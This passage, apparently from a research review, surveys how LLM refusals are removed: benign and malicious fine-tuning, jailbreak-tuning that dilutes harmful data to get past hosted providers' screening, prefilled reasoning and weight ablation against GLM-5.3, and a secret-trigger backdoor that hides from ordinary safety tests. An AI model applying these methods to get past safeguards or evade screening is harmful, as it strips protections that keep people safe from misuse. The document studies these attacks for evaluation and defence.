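Without the 10% limit, the search would sometimes have picked a model too damaged to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues chose the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest StrongREJECT score regardless of ability, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question has ten options. The limit would have rejected any version that scored below about 53%.

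A model can lose most of its knowledge and still score as highly harmful because StrongREJECT does not check whether an answer is correct. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, encountered this problem with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One altered copy scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests. When they read its replies, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers were much worse. They reported results from a lower-scoring copy whose answers were usually detailed.

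MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for general ability. Among altered models whose MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. MMLU-Pro is a much poorer guide to ability in laboratory biology, because changes in its scores bore no relation to changes on a benchmark of biology research skills. A model that stays within the limit has probably kept its general competence, but that doesn't show it would be useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

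The measurement is also somewhat noisy. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so a score of 59% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, not far below the 6 points Qwen3-8B can lose under the limit.

### Losing refusals by accident

A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service or medical notes may unintentionally weaken its refusals. The harmless instructions that Qi and colleagues used are a popular training set. Fine-tuning on a second harmless set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 4.5% to 23.9%. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to refuse.

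TamperBench found the same effect in newer models. The Llama 3 8B chat model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, against 0.85 after malicious tampering. Hossain and colleagues classify harmless fine-tuning as accidental tampering, but they applied the same search to it, keeping whichever of the 40 trials made the model most harmful. No well-meaning company would choose its settings that way, so a typical accident would probably be milder than the 0.35 suggests. The result also means that somebody could weaken a model's refusals using data that no filter would flag.

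Microsoft (2026) similarly warned businesses that fine-tuning after release can readily undo safety training. Small amounts of data can change a model's safety behaviour without making it less useful, so the usual quality tests would not detect the change. Microsoft advises teams to test safety as well as ability whenever they adapt a model.

With open-weight models, nobody can require this. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer's safety evaluation applies only to the exact model tested, not to versions other people make from it. The results from harmless fine-tuning support their argument, since even a version made with good intentions may refuse much less than the original.

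### Opposite patterns in Qwen and Llama

If safety training had a lasting effect on the weights, a safety-trained model should be harder to corrupt than its base model. Among the Qwen3 models, the safety-trained ones were slightly harder to corrupt. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version. The post-trained model refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for the base model, and its harmful answers were a little less specific and convincing. By the StrongREJECT formula, the extra refusals account for roughly two-thirds of the gap and the weaker answers for the rest. In the worst case, the scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89.

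In Llama 3, by contrast, the instruction-trained models usually ended up more harmful than their base versions, clearly so at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. At 8 billion, both versions refused 10% of requests after tampering, but the instruction-trained one gave slightly better answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest that training in following instructions survives the tampering and then helps the attacker. A small sample of replies they read by hand is consistent with this. Before tampering, the smallest Llama base model continued nine of ten harmful requests as if they were unfinished text and answered none. After tampering, it answered eight, though in five of those it first continued writing the request.

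Alibaba has not published how it trained Qwen3 to refuse, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training made the difference. Two model families are also too few to establish a rule. The differences are small compared with the damage from malicious tampering, after which every ordinary model of 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged at least 0.82.

Very small models can look resistant because they are less capable. The smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76, while the 8-billion version averaged 0.84. They refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%), but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

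### Models trained to resist tampering

The five defended copies of Llama 3 8B did little better than the original. One was built with CRL, a method that groups the model's internal representations of harmful requests together. It averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering, the same as the undefended model. It held up better against harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

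TAR, which simulates attacks during training, preserved refusals best. After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, and its worst-case score was 0.12 lower. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a grader that allowed for this still gave the model only 24%, so few developers would release it.

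Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, Qwen3-8B and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Two defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the models were still highly harmful after tampering. Four others changed the average harmfulness of Qwen3-8B and the Llama chat model by at most 0.04 compared with no defence. The seventh, TAR, lowered the Llama chat model's average from 0.85 to 0.79 and made no difference to the other two models.

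Some of these methods might have failed because they were designed for weaker attacks. To test this, Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences against an attack with few training steps and mostly harmless data. One of them, Booster, then cut Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82.

Someone fine-tuning a closed model through a hosted service may have to dilute harmful examples to get past the provider's checks, and a defence that stops a diluted attack could be valuable there. The full-strength result is the relevant one for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can choose how strong to make the attack.

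### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 and the strongest closed models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku). Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost all harmful requests, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80%.

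The fuller study in *Jailbreak-Tuning* covered additional closed models, including GPT-4.1. Murphy and colleagues got past the screening of customers' training data on both OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Claude. Fine-tuning a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models they tested for general knowledge kept their ability after jailbreak-tuning, and the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, lost some.

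A closed model can also lose its refusals this way if outsiders can train it. Publishing the weights lets anyone do that, but a company can also sell fine-tuning access without publishing them. GPT-4o lost its refusals too, so the ease of fine-tuning does not by itself prove that openness causes the problem. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind TamperBench, likewise says in the University of Waterloo announcement that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models.

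Murphy and colleagues go further in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, arguing that releasing any model that others can fine-tune amounts to releasing its "evil twin", equally capable and willing to help with anything. The TamperBench results support this for open-weight models, at least for the sizes tested. The claim is too strong for closed models. In their earlier paper *Illusory Safety*, they write that a simple filter on the models' replies would have protected the closed models against these attacks. OpenAI can add that filter because the altered GPT-4o runs on its own computers, unlike a downloaded copy of R1.

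A host can also screen training data before any harmful reply appears, to limit how much harmful material a customer can use. Even imperfect screening can make a large difference. Google's service did no screening, so Murphy and colleagues could compare training on harmful data alone with training on a heavily diluted mixture like those they used to get past the other companies' checks. Harmful data alone raised harmfulness about 50 percentage points more than the diluted mixture did for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only 10 to 20 points more for the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already very harmful after training on the mixture.

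The host could add its own safety examples to every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies after training was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples, but still far above the original model's 1.8%.

Testing the finished model before the customer can use it is less dependable. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret trigger. It gave harmful replies to 63.3% of requests with the trigger but only 4.2% of those without it, so an ordinary safety test, which wouldn't include the trigger, would have found little wrong.

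If the other safeguards fail, the host can still close the account and delete the altered model. Toh and Jain treat this as a central difference from public weights. They also say that removing safety training is far cheaper with public weights. That may be true, but a fine-tuning job on the closed models cost only $50, which is hardly a deterrent. Hosts can protect their models better by limiting which ones they offer for fine-tuning. The only Claude model in these experiments was the small Claude 3 Haiku, because it was the strongest that Anthropic then made available for fine-tuning.

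### Whether newer models are harder to alter

Fine-tuning experiments give little sign that newer models retain their refusal training better, though that training has improved since Llama 2. Murphy and colleagues found that in several cases the more recent closed model was more vulnerable, as with the two Gemini models. In February 2026 the trade publication TechInformed reported on experiments in which Microsoft researchers weakened the safeguards of released models by training on a single harmful request, with results for 15 models.

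Suppressing refusals directly, without harmful training examples, has not become consistently harder. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open-weight models. Depending on the pair and the method, the newer release kept anywhere from 26 percentage points less refusal than the older one to 37 points more.

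## Case study: GLM-5.3 tested at three levels of access

In September 2026 Anthropic tested prompts, prefilling and changes to the weights on one strong open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Researchers have usually studied these methods separately, on different models.

### A two-week delay before release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During that time, it gave access only to selected security partners. It published the weights on 28 August.

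*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. OpenAI and Anthropic go further by requiring organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, with no end date, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model.

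GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from post-training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that its cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. Some of that growth was deliberate, since Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Filtering the pretraining data might therefore have done little to prevent it, because a model can learn such skills later through practice.

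### Three ways past the refusals

Anthropic published its tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a post on a personal blog, gives the results for 50 runs of each method. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those results.

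| Method | Access it requires | GLM-5.3 complied | 95% range | Same method against Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pretext for the task | Prompts only | 64% (32 of 50) | 50% to 76% | Tried, and Claude refused |
| Prefilled start to the model's reasoning | Control over the start of the reply | 92% (46 of 50) | 81% to 97% | Impossible through Anthropic's interface |
| Refusals removed from the weights | Control over the weights | 100% (50 of 50) | 93% to 100% | Impossible without the weights |

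GLM-5.3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the prefilled runs, the testers wrote the start of that reasoning as though the model had already decided to comply with the request. A reply that begins by complying tends to continue that way.

Only the false-pretext row compares GLM-5.3 directly with Claude. Fasano and colleagues tested "safeguarded" Claude models, so a filter could have contributed to the result as well as Claude's refusal training. The other two rows show what Anthropic prevents its customers from doing, not whether Claude's refusals would survive if someone could prefill its reasoning or change its weights. The small Claude 3 Haiku lost most of its refusals when Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned it, so a newer Claude model might also be vulnerable if its weights leaked.

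### What changes when only the access changes

Every run in Anthropic's test started from the same model, which avoids the differences in training, age, size and ability that complicate comparisons between models. Any part of the rise from 64% to 92% that isn't due to chance therefore comes from differences in what the attacker could do.

The 64% result did not require published weights, however. Anyone could type the same pretext into a hosted copy of GLM-5.3, and whether it worked would depend on the host's filters. The 64% shows how weak the model's refusals are without a filter.

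If attempts were independent, a 64% success rate per attempt would give an 87% chance of at least one success in two attempts and 95% in three. A user who keeps retrying on a private copy might therefore need only a pretext.

Prefilling and altered weights offer a bigger advantage when a project involves many requests. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the model must comply with each one the first time. If the chance of compliance is 64% per step, the attack would succeed about 1% of the time, compared with 43% if the chance is 92%. With a model that never refused, it would always succeed. Retrying failed steps would narrow these gaps, but it takes time and the attacker has to notice each failure.

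### What 50 runs leave uncertain

The difference between the pretext and the prefilled reasoning is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between prefilling and removing the refusals is less certain. A model with a 95% chance of complying in each run would still comply in all 50 runs about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), so these last two methods could be almost equally effective.

The ranges in the table also account only for random variation between runs. If the 50 runs repeated a few scenarios, they are weak evidence of how GLM-5.3 would respond to other malicious tasks. The wording of the pretext matters too, so a different prompt could push the rate above 64%.

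The simulation adds another uncertainty, because a model that detects that its target is fictional might comply more readily than it would against a real one, or refuse more often because the task resembles a safety test. Compliance also shows only that a model will attempt a task, not whether it can complete it.

### The cost of removing the refusals

Anthropic needed about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400, to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, according to Vonk. The company estimates that a team experienced in this work would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Both figures work out to $2 per GPU hour and appear to cover only computing, not salaries.

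The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and 2% to 12% afterwards. This is consistent with the 100% compliance in the simulated tasks, because the refusal rates come from a separate test and 50 runs could easily miss an occasional refusal. The altered model did as well as the original on science questions, which suggests the change left its general abilities mostly intact, although science questions are only an indirect check on hacking ability.

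The cost is far higher than the $2.50 reported for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and the researchers used different methods. A small criminal group could still afford it, and most users would not have to pay it because modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

Running the model is a bigger obstacle. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes, so a user has to own or rent data-centre hardware. A careful host could refuse to run an altered copy, but someone who rents the machines directly can install whatever they like.

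### Why Anthropic and CAISI report different abilities

CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure. Vonk sets its results beside Anthropic's:

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (13.7%) |
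| ExploitBench, best of three with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Binary Exploitation, full takeover of a program's execution | Anthropic | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |

The ExploitBench scores differ so much mainly because the two organisations scored attempts differently. Anthropic counted an attempt only if it produced a complete attack. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, so a model can score well without completing many attacks. CAISI's earlier report on Kimi K3 showed how many tasks reached each milestone towards a full attack.

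By a rough calculation, the extra attempts could explain only part of the gap. If GLM-5.3 had a 12.2% chance of completing each attack, its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.122)³, or about 32%. That figure would be lower if some tasks were much harder than others, because the model would keep failing the same ones. Partial credit and differences in the test set-up must account for the rest of the 61.1%.

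The organisations also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, while CAISI used the best US models by September. GLM-5.3 can therefore be nearly as good as Mythos Preview and still clearly behind the best US models. It came out about four months after Mythos Preview, which fits CAISI's estimate of the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a somewhat longer lag.

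Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold is less well supported than its claim that the model is close to Mythos Preview. Anthropic notes that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the 100-task Binary Exploitation test. But if each model tried each task once, a model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero about 13% of the time and 4% or more about 14% of the time, so a difference of four tasks is weak evidence of a sudden change.

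Anthropic's researchers also tried the models on real software. One researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. An expert chose the target in both sessions, and two successes are too few to estimate how often such attempts fail.

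### Objections to Anthropic's account

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor. Vonk warns against treating the study as proof that closed models are better, since Anthropic benefits commercially from that conclusion. The study also ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could reflect sincere concern while also serving Anthropic's interests.

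Tests by other organizations support Anthropic's findings on ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. Z.ai's own results also show exploitation scores more than doubling. According to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

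The figures for bypassing the safeguards come only from Anthropic. They are consistent with what TamperBench found in smaller models, and anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3. Outsiders can also try the false pretext on Claude, but only Anthropic can test Claude with altered weights.

Z.ai could also object to Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". The company said it had added request screening, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks, and the original model did refuse most openly harmful requests. But only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy, and users can remove it. Anthropic's wording fairly describes how well the weights resist a determined attacker, but it is too harsh on Z.ai's efforts. The *GLM-5.3* model card gives detailed settings for more than a dozen benchmarks but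 no results from the two weeks of safety work, so outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

Another objection is that Anthropic and CAISI both measured the US models' ability with safeguards turned off. That is a sensible test of what a model can do, but the public cannot use those versions. The difference safeguards make can be enormous, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra showed. An attacker without special access would therefore choose between a filtered US model and the full ability of GLM-5.3. Anthropic left Claude's safeguards on for its misuse tests, so Claude's refusals describe the public version, while its ability scores describe the version that vetted users get.

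Safeguards can also obstruct people trying to stop attacks. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after US models declined to help. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

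## Capability tests: what a model that does not refuse can deliver

Base models have had no safety training, yet some score as less harmful than the assistants developers make from them. Hossain and colleagues measured both versions of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, before any tampering. The base version had a StrongREJECT score of 0.31 and the instruction-trained version 0.64. StrongREJECT lowers the score for rambling replies as well as for refusals. After reading a sample of replies, the researchers concluded that the base model probably scored lower because it followed instructions poorly.

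The same confusion can arise when a model is weak in a particular language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), researchers sent 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language, to a model they had not yet fine-tuned. By the usual count, it refused all of them. But a second AI model rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the tested model had often failed to engage with the request. The tested model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. Improving its Hausa might remove this apparent safety, even if nobody tried to weaken its refusals.

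### Getting better answers from base models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that base models given a plain question tend to repeat it, add more questions, supply background, or give an answer of little use. The researchers then put a few example questions and answers in the prompt. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so after several answered questions it tends to answer the next one.

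Five base models were tested on 240 harmful questions. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. The table gives the average of the five ratings. For comparison, the last column gives scores for chat versions of the same models after harmful fine-tuning.

| Model | Base model, plain question | Base model, with examples | Chat model, harmful fine-tuning |
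|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

Given good examples, the base models scored higher than the fine-tuned chat models without further training. But the average score is a poor measure of danger, because a reply can be clear and accurate without helping. Wang and colleagues also tried examples that other researchers had written to make base models behave like polite assistants. With these, Llama 2 70B scored only 1.22 for relevance, meaning it mostly refused or went off topic. Yet it scored 4.99 for both clarity and accuracy, so its average was 3.29, higher than for the plain question. The rating for detail is more informative. It rose from 2.02 to 3.30 with the harmful examples, a real improvement, but still only a little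 above the middle of the scale.

These models are old, and newer base models may need less help. Struppek and colleagues found that repeated asking was often enough with the Qwen3 base models they tested.

Examples have less predictable effects on models with safety training. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave four such models a mix of examples showing helpful answers to harmless and harmful requests. Depending on the model, the harmless examples could make it more or less likely to comply with a harmful request. They found that preference optimisation stopped harmless examples from increasing harmful compliance. Base models have not been through this training stage, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies.

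### The safety gap

A refusal test measures what a model is willing to do, and a knowledge test measures what it could do if it were willing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two into a single score:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the score after someone removes the model's safeguards minus the score before.

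The researchers measured accuracy on a benchmark of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the questions are harmless, but they test knowledge that is also useful for making weapons or attacking computers. The researchers took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that would otherwise have refused got a score. To measure compliance, they used a separate set of openly dangerous questions, with 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks.

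Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 0.10 to 0.95 and leaves accuracy unchanged. For a model with an accuracy of 0.40, the gap is

0.40 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.34

and for a model with an accuracy of 0.75 it is

0.75 × (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.64

Both models became more compliant by the same amount, but the second had more knowledge to give away.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Most of the original models therefore scored below 0.05 whatever their size, while the altered models' scores rose with size. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception,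 complying noticeably more often than the other original models. The gap between original and altered models widened similarly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

A developer who tested only the original models would have seen almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their models and found no sign that any of them had run safety tests with the safeguards removed.

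### What the score leaves out

Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right. If it complied with 95% of requests, its score would be 0.24, which looks like a moderate danger. The usual correction for guessing is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing changes the Llama range from 55%–85% to 40%–80%. The corrected score doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the uncorrected score rises by only about half. In the invented example, the correction reduces the two gaps from 0.34 and 0.64 to 0.17 and 0.57. Uncorrected scores therefore make small models look more dangerous than they are and understate how much knowledge grows with model size.

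Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model complies equally often with questions it can answer correctly and questions it can't. This assumption matters little once the safeguards are gone. With an accuracy of 0.75 and compliance of 0.95, the share of questions the model answers correctly must be between 0.70 and 0.75 whether or not the assumption holds, and the product is 0.71.

More seriously, picking the right answer out of four doesn't show that a model can give practical help. Someone trying to make a weapon has to plan the work, notice when a step has failed and find out why. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their score is an indirect measure, and that it will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They know of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.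 The score is useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.64 doesn't mean a model can supply 64% of what an attacker needs.

The safety-gap toolkit applies mainly to assistants. It expects a chat format and may need changes before it can test base models, according to *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

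In August 2025, OpenAI reported a more demanding test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

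The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking puzzles from security competitions.

The biology version did about as well as OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the researchers used in a form without refusals. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528, with a browser.

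The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. On one written test about making biological weapons, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the altered version scored below the experts even after training specifically for that skill. A multiple-choice benchmark would not show this difference.

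The training made little difference to hacking ability. The original gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained version did slightly better on professional-level competition puzzles, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the model still scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, got through any of the simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon on good ideas.

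The researchers also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many tries might be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but would be much harder for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and the company had placed o3 below it. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI's internal safety advisers decided that the altered gpt-oss was also below High in both biology and hacking, and OpenAI released the weights. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well.

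OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result supported a release it had been preparing. Some of its choices did make gpt-oss look more dangerous, though. It gave the harmful training only to gpt-oss and compared it with unaltered copies of R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which might also have improved with such training. However, the small training sets and the simple software that let the model use tools could have made the altered model look too weak.

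Wallace and colleagues themselves also raise a problem with judging each release against the models already available. If every new open-weight model scores 3 points above the last, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the best open-weight model is 30 points better. They therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

### How the comparison has aged

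The comparison with o3 was already a little dated when it came out. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent the month before and was treating it as "High" in biology, so o3 was no longer the company's most concerning model in that field.

The hacking results are much more out of date. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further. OpenAI and AISI used different networks, and AISI counted partial progress, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a downloadable model can now carry out a good part of a long attack by itself, and the newer GLM-5.3 is even stronger.

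None of this changes what OpenAI found about gpt-oss-120b with the training methods of 2025. But a developer releasing a model now could reuse only OpenAI's method and would need new results, because both the model and the open-weight competition would be far more capable.

### What removing refusals costs

OpenAI had the skill to remove refusals without damaging the model. Cruder methods can do more harm to the model's abilities, and the amount of harm varies widely by method. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared jailbreak-tuning with refusal ablation on six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, three of them reasoning models.

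| Average effect across six models | Jailbreak-tuning | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Change in false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Change in summaries that misstate the original text | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |

In the last row, Llama 3.1 8B misstated the original text in 96.7% of its summaries after jailbreak-tuning, up from 54.7%. Someone relying on that model for technical instructions would get compliant answers but could trust few of them. Dombrowski and colleagues had similarly found that fine-tuning typically reduced the rated quality of their models' answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation had almost no effect.

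Refusal ablation and jailbreak-tuning were each better at removing refusals on three of the six models. Ablation reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 98.4% to 9.9%, but it reduced the rate for a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B only from 81.2% to 70.6%. The Qwen model was also the only one of the six to lose more ability from ablation than from jailbreak-tuning.

The comparison is also somewhat biased against fine-tuning. Halloran's training data was almost entirely harmless text, which helps to get harmful examples past a hosted service's checks but is unnecessary for someone who has the weights. Some of the lost ability may have come from the harmless text, and other training settings might have avoided it. Hossain and colleagues found highly harmful versions of every model even when they capped the loss of ability, so the 13.4% loss reflects one procedure, and a patient attacker could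 probably reduce it.

An attacker's gain also depends on how often the model refused in the first place. Halloran gave the models 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. The original Llama 3.1 8B already helped with 98.1% of them, and refusal ablation raised this only to 98.6%. For Qwen3 4B, ablation raised the rate from 67.7% to 98.0%.

### Altered models that are more optimistic

Ability tests may miss other changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, July 2026) examined whether refusal ablation affects a model's judgement on a task unrelated to refusal. It tested Google's Gemma 4 26B, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, and a publicly available copy of each with its refusals removed. Once a week for 18 weeks, the models had to predict whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Fafuła ran each prediction five times on each model, for a total of 21,600 decisions.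 All four models received the same evidence in the same words, and none refused.

The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). For Qwen, the difference was 7.4 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 9.7). Both altered models also used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain" when asked to criticise their own decisions. They still followed the required format, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

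On a scale of 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in the altered Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the altered Gemma. This doesn't neatly fit the idea that removing refusals makes a model bolder in general. If the refusal direction represents something like danger, as Arditi and colleagues thought possible, a model without it could well be more optimistic.

The extra optimism did not make the models better at predicting. The main index rose by 15.4% over the period, so a model that predicted rises more often was bound to look good. In weeks when the market rose, the altered Gemma's picks among the largest companies gained 0.57% on average, while the original's lost 0.04%. In weeks when it fell, the altered model's picks lost 0.61% and the original's gained 0.05%.

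The optimism result is the most reliable part of the study, because Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data. A second registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed. The list of doubtful words was supposed to be fixed in advance but was not, so the finding that relies on it is exploratory. Fafuła also had to discard a whole run of the altered Gemma because a faulty file in that copy garbled its instructions. A casual user of the same copy might never notice the fault.

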